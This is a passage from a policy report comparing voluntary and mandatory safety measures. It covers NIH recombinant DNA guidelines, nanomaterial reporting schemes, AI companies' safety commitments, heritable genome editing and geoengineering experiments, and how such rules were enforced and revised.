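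Australia's plan is broader than the state laws. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that companies would have to secure their models throughout development, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks and adapt as standards change. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the country's AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. The government announced the plan the same day it released recommendations from a review of an incident in which OpenAI agents gained access to an Australian government health website.

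The plan does not yet define a frontier company, set a starting date, or say who will choose the evaluators and whether the evaluators must finish before a model is released. Australia can penalise companies that operate there, but the leading companies train their models elsewhere, so its regulator would need their cooperation, or the American government's, to examine a model before anyone else could use it.

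## Voluntary measures: who complies and who stays outside

Australia plans penalties, but many safety measures for new technologies have none. The people who write them need another way to get people to comply, and they have little influence over anyone who never agreed to the measure.

### What gives a measure force

A measure can gain force without its own statute if someone controls something that the people it covers need, such as money, customers or a good reputation.

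| Means | Whom it works on | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Funding conditions | Researchers and universities that depend on the funder | Companies and privately funded laboratories |
| Journal policy | Academics who need publications | Companies that keep results secret, and people who announce them elsewhere |
| Purchasing | Suppliers that want the buyer's business | Suppliers with enough other customers |
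| Insurance and liability | Firms with assets to lose, if victims can trace the harm | Firms with little money, and harms too large for anyone to pay for |
| Legal presumptions | Companies that already have a legal duty to meet | Anyone the law doesn't reach |
| Reputation | Well-known companies, and scientists who rely on colleagues | Unknown firms, and people who benefit from notoriety |

The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA relied on funding to encourage compliance, and the new American policy on DNA orders uses both funding and purchasing. The European code of practice for AI makes it easier for signatories to show that they comply with the AI Act.

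In the 1890s American fire insurers helped pay for an electrical testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. Electric wiring was still fairly new, but the insurers could estimate the cost of its faults from about a decade of claims. An insurer that cannot estimate a new risk may exclude it from the policy, and then it has no reason to check the customer's precautions.

Liability can make a voluntary standard nearly binding, because a court may treat the standard as evidence of what a careful company would do. But following common practice is not a complete defence. In 1932 an American appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios, although few tug owners supplied them.

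A public promise can create a legal risk for the company that makes it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers by breaking such a promise. A breach is easier to prove when the promise is precise, which gives companies' lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording.

### Companies and the recombinant DNA rules

The 1976 NIH guidelines did not bind companies that received no federal money. Most industries decided to follow them anyway, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a brief for Congress (Johnson, 1982).

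In January 1980 NIH gave companies a formal way to comply voluntarily. According to Talbot, a company could register its experiments, ask NIH what a rule meant and have a new host and vector certified. It could also submit its biosafety committee's membership for NIH to check against the requirements. NIH promised to protect trade secrets.

By mid-1983, 51 companies had registered their committees. Talbot does not report how many companies were doing such work, so the figure does not give a compliance rate. Registration also shows only that a company had set up the right kind of committee, not how carefully it ran its laboratories.

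Large-scale production provides better evidence. The guidelines required NIH's approval for certain experiments with more than 10 litres of culture. Companies voluntarily submitted plans to exceed that limit for human insulin, growth hormone, somatostatin and interferon, and NIH approved the plans after its committee studied them. These were some of the most valuable products in the new industry, so a delay could have been expensive.

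Some of this compliance was not entirely voluntary. Besides Cambridge, Talbot lists Princeton, Amherst, Waltham, Berkeley, Emeryville, New York State and Maryland as places that had made the guidelines mandatory. Congress had also considered extending the guidelines to industry but never did. And a company that wanted to sell a drug would eventually need approval from the Food and Drug Administration, so it had little to gain from a reputation for ignoring another federal health agency.

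NIH kept its guidelines partly mandatory. In 1981 David Baltimore and another member of its advisory committee proposed turning them into a voluntary code for everyone, with no penalties. In February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. A later edition (NIH 1994) still had separate sections on compliance and voluntary compliance.

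### Nanomaterials in Britain and the United States

Nanomaterials are substances with structures roughly 1 to 100 billionths of a metre across. At that size a familiar chemical can behave in new ways, which makes it useful in products such as sunscreen and paint but may also make it harmful. In the mid-2000s the British and American governments decided to ask which nanomaterials were on sale and who made them, because regulators did not know.

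The British environment department, Defra, held a consultation before starting a two-year voluntary reporting scheme in September 2006. In its response to the consultation, Defra (2006) explained that there was very little evidence for judging the risks, which made it hard to tell whether existing rules covered them. Chemistry World's *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting scheme* quotes the minister, Lord Rooker, as calling it "critical that as many companies and organizations as possible get involved".

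Defra's Voluntary Reporting Scheme received few submissions. Bergeson (2008), in *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*, counts nine in the first twenty months, two of them from academics, and none in the latest quarter. By then Defra was paying for a telephone survey to learn more about the companies. The final total seems to have been 11.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started a similar scheme in January 2008. Companies could report what they already knew about their materials in a basic programme, or help pay for new tests in an in-depth one. EPA's *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)* estimated that about 600 companies made or used nanomaterials, and assumed that half of the large ones and a quarter of the small ones would take part.

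| | What EPA expected | What it had by December 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in the basic programme | 180 companies | 29 companies and trade associations |
| Materials reported | 240 | 123 |
| Participants in the testing programme | 5 to 25 | 4 |

The comparison is a little unfair, since EPA's forecast covered three years and the scheme had been running for less than one. But EPA had asked for reports within six months, and had approached more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations to get them. The number of materials also makes participation look broader than it was, because one supplier, Strem Chemicals, accounted for more than 50 of the 123.

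EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) compared the submissions with two public databases and estimated that companies had not reported about 90 per cent of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale. Very few submissions included toxicity studies. EPA still judged the scheme a success because it had learned much about how companies used and handled the materials. But it admitted that most companies were "not inclined to voluntarily test" them.

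The companies' reluctance is easy to understand. A company that took part could have its name on EPA's website, but each report would take about 150 hours and cost roughly $8,000. The company might also discover that it should have filed a legal notice before making its material. Commenters had asked EPA to let such companies file late without a penalty, but in *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* (2008), the notice that launched the scheme, EPA refused to exempt participants from any legal requirement. Through the scheme, EPA did find several companies that needed to file notices.

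EPA had also warned that it would consider the response when deciding whether to use its legal powers. This was a weak threat to any single company, because a rule would come anyway if most others stayed out, and the company could avoid a rule without reporting if most others took part. Richard Denison of the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, thought EPA should have made the threat more definite. In *Nano Confessions*, he recalls that a varied group of stakeholders had urged the agency to develop mandatory reporting rules alongside the scheme and to limit the scheme's basic part to six months, but EPA did not develop the rules.

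The EPA eventually issued a rule in January 2017, eight years after the interim report. The rule required companies to report existing information once for each material. Denison (2015), in *Why is the nanotech industry so intent on keeping EPA from doing its job?*, blamed the industry for much of the delay.

Even then, few reports arrived. In 2020 EPA expected 285 respondents a year, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell (2020). EPA's *Chemical-Specific Rules under the Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(a)* later recorded only 37 companies since 2017, and 27 reports in the latest three-year period. Some companies may have ignored the rule, but many didn't have to report. The rule, as published in the government's online collection of regulations (eCFR), exempts small firms and most materials that companies had already notified EPA about since 2005. It also spares participants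 in the voluntary scheme from repeating what they had reported, a reward EPA had not promised them at the start.

France did much better with a mandatory register that opened in 2013. According to ANSES, the agency that runs it, manufacturers, importers and distributors must report if they handle more than 100 grams a year. Food Packaging Forum counts 3,409 declarations from 933 companies and other bodies in the first round, and National Law Review's *French Ministry Publishes Report on Nanomaterial Registrations Received in 2015* counts 14,584 two years later. These figures exaggerate the difference, because French companies report every year and several may declare the same substance. The first round covered between 243 and 422 substances. Still, France learned roughly what was on its market and in what quantities. The American rule was mandatory too, so France's success probably owes a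 lot to the low threshold and the yearly reports from the whole supply chain.

### Scoring AI companies against their promises

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting the models' weights from theft and reporting what the models could and could not do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

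In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on about three-quarters of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple scored 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

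Companies averaged 17 per cent for protecting model weights, and eleven scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 per cent, but this does not match the individual scores.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had agreements that let a federal institute examine their models. Companies averaged 92 per cent for labelling AI-generated images and sound, but half of them made no such models and received full marks by default.

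A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its commitment. For most of the commitments, the companies had never agreed to publish such evidence. Some had good reason not to, since a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could help a thief. But the White House had set up no other way to check, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company with a zero kept its commitment without publishing evidence or failed to keep it.

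The scores also do not show that the pledges changed the companies' behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, against 45 per cent for the eight that joined in September, but the researchers suspect that the early signatories' business already fitted the commitments better. Measuring the effect of the pledges would require knowing what the companies were doing before they signed.

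The Seoul commitments of 2024 were easier to check, because each company had to publish its safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. Four companies later joined the original sixteen, and twelve of the twenty had published a framework by the end of 2025. One of the twelve, xAI, produced a draft in time for Paris, promised a final version within three months, and published it about three months late.

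Researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded the twelve frameworks in 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best parts of every framework would have scored only 52 per cent. The scores were low partly because the standard was demanding, and the companies had not promised to match the nuclear industry. Hardly any framework specified the level of capability at which the company would stop development, which is more troubling because the companies had promised in Seoul to stop if necessary.

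Even a company with a framework may disagree with outsiders about what it promised. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish the model's safety information until weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was meeting them. The commitments had not created a body that could settle the dispute.

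By September 2026 the leading companies were offering to let outsiders check more of their work. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI also backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would require companies to let in outside evaluators during development. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warned that evaluators alone "can't change companies' behavior". She wanted companies to be required to fix the problems evaluators found.

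### Heritable genome editing

The AI companies had signed voluntary commitments, but scientists who edit human embryos may never have agreed to hold back, and they can cause harm that their colleagues condemned in advance. A change made in an early embryo can reach every cell of the resulting child, including eggs or sperm, and so pass to later generations. CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that researchers developed in 2012, made such changes much easier.

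In December 2015, Baltimore chaired a summit on the subject held by the American, British and Chinese academies in Washington. The organisers said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. They said laboratory research could continue.

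The organisers did not name anyone to decide when these conditions had been met. In an essay excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing*, one of the few non-scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference argued that a group dominated by scientists was too self-interested and unrepresentative to settle such broad questions.

In November 2018, just before the second summit opened in Hong Kong, news broke that twin girls had been born from embryos edited by He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen. He had tried to alter the CCR5 gene so that the girls would resist HIV. Their father had the virus, but clinics could already safely prevent fathers from passing it on. The data He presented in Hong Kong suggested that neither girl had the natural mutation known to give protection, and that the editing might not have reached all of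 their cells.

He Jiankui justified his experiment with language from a 2017 report by the American academies, which had concluded that trials might one day be permissible for serious diseases, under strict oversight and if there was no reasonable alternative. His application for ethical approval cited the report as though it had given permission. He and his colleagues also published their own ethical principles, one of which limited editing to serious disease, but the journal that published them later retracted them. The summit's conditions were loose enough for someone to declare that he had met them, which would have been harder if they had included a numerical test or named an authority to decide.

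Peer pressure also failed to stop He. Several American scientists knew or suspected what he was planning, and some advised him against it, but none warned the public. Baltimore called the affair "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community". Journals could do little, because He announced the births on YouTube.

Chinese health ministry rules had forbidden implanting edited embryos since 2003, but they carried no criminal penalty. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The court found that the group had forged ethical review documents. In March 2021 China made implanting an edited embryo a separate crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

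Scientists disagreed about how firmly to respond. The organisers of the Hong Kong summit condemned the experiment but called for a "translational pathway" towards responsible trials. In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Paul Berg, asked governments for an initial moratorium of about five years. The third summit, in London in 2023, concluded that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time".

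Companies entered embryo editing in 2025. Preventive, a San Francisco start-up, raised about $30 million from investors who included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. It said it would first study whether embryo editing could be made safe, and would not go ahead if it couldn't. Another American start-up, Manhattan Genomics, planned to work on correcting disease genes in embryos. In May 2025, three organisations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium.

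The threat of losing federal grants worked on academic biologists in the 1970s, but it has little effect on these start-ups because the US government does not fund research that destroys human embryos. Since 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial of an edited embryo, through a clause it must renew each year. A company could go abroad. A survey published in 2020 found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy and that none expressly allowed it, which leaves a fair number of countries without a clear ban.

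### Reflecting sunlight

Geoengineering also has people who stay outside voluntary measures. The best-known proposal is to spread fine particles in the stratosphere, where they would reflect a little sunlight and cool the planet, as large volcanic eruptions do. It might work quickly and fairly cheaply, but it could also shift rainfall, and temperatures would jump if people suddenly stopped adding particles.

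In March 2010 more than 150 people met at Asilomar to discuss rules for climate engineering research. The organisers chose the place to recall the 1975 conference there on recombinant DNA. Some critics distrusted them because the head of the charity that arranged the meeting had worked for a company, run by her son, that hoped to profit from fertilising the ocean. The organisers later published five principles, which included serving the collective benefit, sharing research openly and involving the public. The principles did not set a size below which an experiment could go ahead, or any equivalent of the containment levels of 1975. No agency was in a position to adopt the result as the NIH had done after the 1975 conference, because no single agency paid for most of the research.

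A small experiment planned at Harvard University shows how much a voluntary process can do when researchers accept it. The project, SCoPEx, would have sent a balloon about 20 kilometres up, released up to 2 kilograms of a substance such as chalk dust, and measured how the particles behaved. That much dust would not have noticeably affected the climate, and opponents objected mainly to where the research might lead.

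Harvard appointed an outside advisory committee for its balloon project in 2019. The project team planned to test its equipment in a 2021 flight over northern Sweden, without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous people of the region, and Swedish environmental groups objected to the flight and complained that nobody had consulted them. The committee recommended postponing the flight until the team had engaged with the Swedish public. The flight never took place, and Harvard announced the end of the project in March 2024.

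An American start-up called Make Sunsets released sulphur dioxide from balloons in Mexico in 2022, with no public consultation and hardly any scientific measurement. It sells "cooling credits" to customers who want to offset their emissions. Mexico responded in January 2023 by announcing a ban. The company continued in the United States, where an old weather modification law required little more than a report to the government. In April 2025 the EPA demanded information about its activities. The company's releases have been far too small to affect the climate.

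Stardust, a company with Israeli founders, is a more serious effort. It raised $60 million in 2025 to develop a reflective particle whose composition it had kept secret. The company says it would deploy the particle only if governments requested it, but it would profit from such a request.

The advisory process worked as intended for SCoPEx, the only group that had submitted to it. It is partly true that the process stopped careful scientists while careless ones carried on, since SCoPEx would have published its measurements. But Make Sunsets would probably have launched its balloons whatever Harvard did, and many opponents of SCoPEx wanted neither project.

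### Whether it takes a threat of law

Many people who study regulation suspect that voluntary measures work only when companies fear a law. The nanomaterial schemes fit this view well, since the threat of a law was vague and most companies stayed away. In the American talks on facial recognition, companies that faced no federal rule refused even a modest consent requirement. Biotechnology companies, by contrast, registered with NIH soon after Congress had debated bringing them under the rules, and the AI developers that signed the European code already had legal duties.

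But these cases do not isolate the effect of the threat. Public alarm makes legislators threaten a law and makes companies careful about their reputations, so the threat and the caution tend to appear together. The White House pledges offer a slightly better comparison because all sixteen companies faced much the same prospect of federal regulation, yet their scores ranged from 13 to 83 per cent. Other factors must explain most of that spread, perhaps how well the promises suited each company's business and how many safety staff it had. Every company published its models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise them.

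Scientists have sometimes complied with voluntary measures when no law was expected. Congress had no bill ready when biologists deferred their experiments in 1974, and influenza researchers paused theirs in 2012 before the US government had written its rules. Both groups were small, their members depended on one another's good opinion, and they gave up only some of their work for a limited time. It is much harder to find a large, competitive industry that has accepted a costly measure for years without some legal pressure.

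Legal requirements don't guarantee compliance either. Only 37 companies reported under EPA's mandatory rule on nanomaterials in more than six years, and China's 2003 rules did not stop He Jiankui. The threat of legislation can even make matters worse if companies move to a country with weaker rules or do just enough to persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary.

The claim is strongest for people who never agreed to anything. A pledge cannot bind them, and they may not care what other scientists think. But they need help from people who have more to lose. A company that wants to edit embryos needs a fertility clinic, and one that wants to dim the sun needs aircraft. If a country revokes the licence of any clinic that implants an edited embryo, it doesn't have to find every start-up that wants to edit embryos.

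## Revising the measures as evidence arrives

Researchers with federal grants generally followed NIH's 1976 rules on recombinant DNA, but within six months, according to Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, the rules clearly needed revision. NIH had promised to revise them often but had not said how, partly because it wanted to avoid the slow routines of regulatory agencies. Opponents of the research therefore fought over the procedure for making changes, and the rules stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years.

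In the meantime, researchers needed NIH's advance approval for any change to an ongoing project. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the NIH advisory committee, wrote the foreword to Fredrickson's later memoir. He suspects that the lack of a procedure for revising the rules was a bigger problem than their strictness, because any proposal to loosen them could look like a violation of a fixed code. Britain had started with minimum rules and let a central advisory group develop them case by case, much as judges develop common law.

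### The Falmouth workshop

In June 1977 specialists in gut bacteria and infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review what was known about *E. coli* K-12, the usual laboratory host. Talbot reports that they agreed K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a pathogen.

To cause an epidemic, a bacterium has to survive in the gut, compete with the microbes already there, damage its host and spread to other people. K-12 had lost much of this ability during decades in laboratories, and one added gene would not restore it. Volunteers who swallowed K-12 got rid of it within days. Researchers had also deliberately added genes from disease-causing bacteria to K-12 without producing a fully virulent germ.

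That spring, Roy Curtiss, who had argued for tighter restrictions in 1974, had reached a similar conclusion. His laboratory at the University of Alabama had developed the weakened strain χ1776, and his experiments persuaded him that K-12 hosts and their vectors posed no danger to people.

The Falmouth conclusion applied only to K-12 itself. Some participants objected that it was still an open question whether the bacterium could pass its plasmids to hardier strains. A bacterium that made a hormone could also harm the person carrying it without causing an epidemic. The workshop gave NIH good reason to relax many of its rules, but it did not cover every hazard raised in 1975.

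NIH held separate meetings on viruses and plant diseases. At Ascot, England, in January 1978, virologists concluded that putting viral DNA into *E. coli* K-12 was generally no more dangerous than handling the virus itself, and often less so. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of European molecular biologists' part in the debate, finds that most of the Ascot recommendations went into the revised American rules.

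### The polyoma experiments

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH tested one of the original fears directly. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice easily and can cause tumours in newborn hamsters. If K-12 carrying all the polyoma genes could infect a mouse, the mouse would make antibodies that a blood test could detect. They put the viral DNA into weakened K-12, using plasmids in some tests and phages in others, and fed or injected mice with the modified bacteria.

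Rowe, Martin and their colleagues first needed to know how infectious the viral DNA was without any bacteria. *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979) reported that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than whole virus at infecting mice. The average infective dose by injection was still only a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of a microgram. Mice that ate micrograms of the DNA, at least a thousand times as much, did not become infected.

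In the plasmid tests, published in March 1979, live bacteria carrying the complete viral genome infected none of the mice that ate them or were injected with them. But injected phages carrying two linked copies of the genome could infect mice, though much less efficiently than the virus itself.

NIH treated the experiments as strong evidence of safety, while critics emphasised the phage result. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in *Nature* that the tests had not covered all the risks. Grist, an environmental news outlet, reports a harsher reading by the historian of science Susan Wright. It quotes the planners of the risk experiments as saying that using known pathogens made more scientific sense but would send them "politically in the wrong direction". One called the problem "molecular politics, not molecular biology". The article claims that the weakened bacteria gave some test animals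 tumours and that no major journal published the disturbing results. The claim about publication looks overstated, because the team reported its hamster tumour tests in *Science* later in 1979.

According to Grist, the planners chose weakened bacteria because they were unlikely to do harm. That choice is easier to defend than the article suggests, since the 1976 rules required weakened hosts for much of this work, and it made sense to test what laboratories would use. But the results gave less support for loosening the rules on ordinary K-12, and none of the tests could show what a different virus or a toxin gene would do.

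The experiments were also slow to start. In May 1977 opponents sued to stop them, and the court did not rule for NIH until March 1978. The rules themselves required the strictest containment for the work. In his memoir, Fredrickson calls it a paradox that the restrictions agreed at Asilomar made it harder to find out how large the risks were.

### The revision of December 1978

The first revision relied mainly on expert judgement of older evidence. The polyoma results came out too late to be its published basis. The NIH committee began redrafting in January 1977, and NIH published its proposal that September and held a two-day hearing in December. Critics challenged some of the new containment levels, and the meetings on viruses and plant diseases led to more changes.

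NIH published a second proposal in July 1978, which filled 136 pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It consisted of the proposed rules, an assessment of their environmental impact, and a "decision document" that explained each change and why NIH had rejected other suggestions. Talbot records that NIH mailed copies to more than 2,500 people who had shown an interest, allowed 60 days for comment and received 170 responses. The health department's chief lawyer then chaired a public hearing in September.

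The final rules came out on 22 December and took effect on 2 January 1979, two years after the committee started work. They generally lowered the containment levels and exempted the classes of experiment that NIH thought least hazardous. They also gave some discretion back to universities. Researchers could now apply for an exception to do a prohibited experiment.

NIH also suggested that people who wanted special precautions should have to justify them, whereas in 1976 researchers had to show that an experiment was safe enough for a lower level of precaution. Changing who has the burden of proof can matter as much as new data, because the evidence on many experiments will never be conclusive.

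Fredrickson thought the department's legal review added only a few weeks and a modest procedural burden. In return, even determined opponents could no longer complain that NIH had failed to consult the public.

### A change every three months

The 1978 rules included a procedure for changing them:

1. Anyone could send NIH a proposal.
2. NIH published it for comment at least 30 days before a regular committee meeting.
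3. The committee discussed the proposal and the comments in public, and members of the public could speak.
4. The committee voted on whether to recommend the change.
5. The responsible official made the decision and published it.

The official was the NIH director until June 1981 and then the director of its institute for infectious diseases. NIH used the procedure to change the rules about every three months. Johnson lists the larger revisions.

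| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| January 1980 | Lower physical containment for many K-12 experiments; many researchers notify only their local safety committee |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for other hosts; less reporting to NIH |
| July 1981 | Exemption for most work with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Rules stay mandatory for institutions with NIH funding, with advance review for certain experiments |

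About 80 per cent of recombinant DNA experiments used K-12, so the 1981 exemption covered most work in the field. The exemption began with a letter from representatives of local safety committees, who would probably not have had such a direct way to change a statute.

The polyoma results were available for these later decisions. NIH had also adopted a plan for further risk experiments in September 1979, and it updated the plan as results came in.

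Dropping central review risked letting hazards go unnoticed. The committee had once rejected an application that failed to mention that the species supplying the DNA could make a potent neurotoxin. It caught the omission because one member happened to know the species, and a local committee might have missed it.

### The end of case-by-case review

By about 1982 the committee had finished most of the work that the Asilomar scientists had planned for it. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, a history of the rules on altering human genes, describes how the committee began preparing in 1983 to review experiments that put genes into patients. A working group under Walters wrote a list of questions for researchers to answer, and the first authorised experiment took place in 1990.

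The procedure for changing the rules still existed, though it could be slow. In June 1993 the head of a biosafety association asked NIH to update its list classifying microbes by hazard. The proposal was still on the agenda for March 1995, according to a notice in the Federal Register (1995). Quarterly meetings give members regular opportunities to decide, but they can still postpone a decision.

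In 1996 the NIH director, Harold Varmus, tried to abolish the committee. The Food and Drug Administration had built its own expertise in gene therapy, and researchers complained about having to go through two reviews. Several groups objected, including the American Society for Microbiology, and the committee survived. But in 1997 it lost its role in approving individual trials, and it then publicly discussed only those that raised new questions.

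Jesse Gelsinger, a relatively healthy 18-year-old, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. NIH then tightened the procedure. If the committee chose a trial for public discussion, researchers had to wait for that discussion before enrolling patients. In 2019 NIH ended the committee's review of individual trials, renamed the committee, and gave it a broader role advising on emerging biotechnology.

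### Why Congress passed no law

Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, and more than 100 witnesses testified. None of the bills reached a vote of the full House or Senate. The main bills would have extended federal rules to private companies, but members disagreed about who should enforce the rules and whether towns and states could set stricter ones.

Biologists had paid little attention to the proposed legislation until February 1977, when NIH invited leading scientists to read parts of it, including its heavy penalties. They and their organisations then lobbied hard against the bills. The Falmouth conclusion and Curtiss's change of mind helped them, as did new evidence that bacteria and higher organisms might exchange DNA in nature. By June 1978 six senators, including Edward Kennedy, who had sponsored the main Senate bill, had acknowledged that a law was unlikely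 and asked the health department to use its existing powers instead.

The lack of a law probably made it easier to loosen the rules. If Congress had written the 1976 containment levels into a statute, it would have had to vote again to change them, and few legislators want to risk being blamed for an accident after relaxing a safety law. But Congress could instead have required an agency to set the levels and review them regularly. That might have prevented the two-and-a-half-year freeze, though the agency could have faced even more lawsuits over each change.

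Private companies stayed outside the mandatory rules. In May 1979 the NIH committee voted 9 to 6, with 6 abstentions, in favour of making compliance compulsory for institutions without NIH funding, but the health secretary chose a voluntary scheme. The committee began reviewing companies' plans for large-scale production that September, but it had no expert in industrial fermentation until January 1981. Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, complained that it was endorsing projects it had no authority over. The voluntary scheme turned out well, but it would have been a poor arrangement if the hazards had been real.

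### Whether the early rules were too strict

James Watson signed the 1974 letter but came to regret it. He argued that nobody had evidence of any danger and that scientists were wasting time and money protecting against an imaginary one. The precautions did have some clear drawbacks. While NIH prohibited the cloning of hepatitis B virus, two European groups gained about a year's head start. NIH's director spent at least half his time on recombinant DNA between 1976 and 1978.

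Walters defends the early caution, which he thinks delayed the research by two or three years at most. In 1975 people knew that germs and tumour viruses could endanger laboratory workers, but had no firm basis for estimating what recombinant DNA would do. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) acknowledged that confidence in the rules rested on scientists' judgement, without adequate data, and that people could easily imagine how someone might be injured. Russell (1984) examined the responses of 32 countries in *The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology* and found that they proceeded in small steps and settled for satisfactory rather than optimal safeguards.

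Walters also believes that the early warning made the public more confident that scientists would be honest about later risks. He contrasts that warning with the false reassurances about the blood supply early in the AIDS epidemic. This is plausible, but confidence did not come quickly, as Fredrickson describes "half a decade of recriminations and anxiety" after Asilomar. The open revision of 1978 may have done more for public trust than the moratorium did.

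Caution was reasonable in 1975, but it didn't justify every detail of the rules. Fredrickson later conceded that the molecular biologists should have consulted more experts on infection, who might have persuaded the committee to set lower containment levels for some work from the start. The long freeze is harder to defend, because by the middle of 1977 NIH had much better evidence and no quick way to act on it.

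### Why "no harm followed" does not settle it

By 1983 researchers had made millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated harm. Critics of the precautions can cite this record to argue that the work was always safe and the precautions were unnecessary, while defenders can argue that if the work was dangerous, the precautions may have prevented an accident.

Suppose someone in 1975 thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the hazard was real. Suppose also that containment had a 95 per cent chance of preventing a real hazard from causing visible harm for several years. If those years passed without visible harm, the estimate should fall only slightly, to about 9.5 per cent. If researchers had worked without containment, and a real hazard had a 90 per cent chance of causing visible harm in that time, the same years without visible harm would lower the estimate to about 1 per cent.

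The years after 1981 are therefore more informative, because thousands of laboratories were working with K-12 under few restrictions. Their record is good evidence that ordinary K-12 experiments are safe, but much weaker evidence about the safety of the experiments that remained restricted, such as cloning genes for powerful toxins.

Whether the caution was reasonable depends on what people knew in 1975, what they could have found out, and how burdensome the precautions were. Even perfect knowledge of the hazard would not settle the question. Buying fire insurance is not a mistake just because the house never burns down, though the policy may still have been too expensive.

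### What a revision procedure needs

The NIH rules show the value of setting a procedure for changes before anyone needs it. The procedure should state who can propose a change, when someone must decide and what standard the decision must meet. The NIH's standing procedure had no firm deadline for decisions, which allowed the 1993 proposal to drag on. Publishing the reasons for decisions also helps, especially when a proposal is rejected, because critics can then see which evidence might change the outcome.

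When a rule is based on a guess, somebody also has to fund experiments that test the guess, and there must be a safe way to permit them even when they fall into the restricted category. Outsiders should help design the experiments, because people who want a restriction lifted may choose a test they expect to pass. This concern is the most serious part of the criticism of the polyoma work.

NIH both funded and regulated recombinant DNA research, which gave critics a reason to distrust the relaxation of the rules. In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, Wright (2016) traces the rise and fall of the controls in the United States and Britain, using records from inside and outside the formal policy process. Wright rejects the view that policy simply followed the science, because much was still uncertain when governments dropped the controls. Walters thinks the NIH arrangement worked reasonably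 well, but sees good theoretical arguments for having future committees report to someone other than the research funder.

A procedure should also let officials tighten rules quickly. NIH's 30-day notice suited a proposal to relax containment, since waiting only delayed some research. After an accident, a month could be too long. An official could impose a temporary restriction at once and then seek comments on whether to keep it. An expiry date would prevent the restriction from becoming permanent because nobody reviewed it.

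### Secret evidence and fast-moving technologies

Open review becomes difficult when the evidence is secret. Companies that submitted plans to NIH wanted to protect their trade secrets, so the committee discussed the plans in closed sessions. Some members refused to attend, and the committee lost part of its expertise and range of opinion. A company could also ask in advance whether NIH would have to release a document, and withdraw it if so.

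Security measures, such as the classified AI threshold in the June 2026 order, are harder to revise openly because publishing the evidence could help an attacker. If outside reviewers with security clearance check the evidence, they can at least publish how often they disagreed with the agency.

Evidence is harder to build up when the technology itself changes quickly. E. coli K-12 was much the same organism in 1981 as in 1977, so each study added to what people knew about it. An AI developer may replace a model within months, and evidence that the old model was safe may not apply to the new one. Meeting more often would help only if testing could keep pace with new models.

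Regulators can deal with some of this by making each permission expire when the product changes substantially, but they would then have to define a substantial change. This was easier for NIH, because a laboratory knew when it had switched from E. coli K-12 to a different bacterium.
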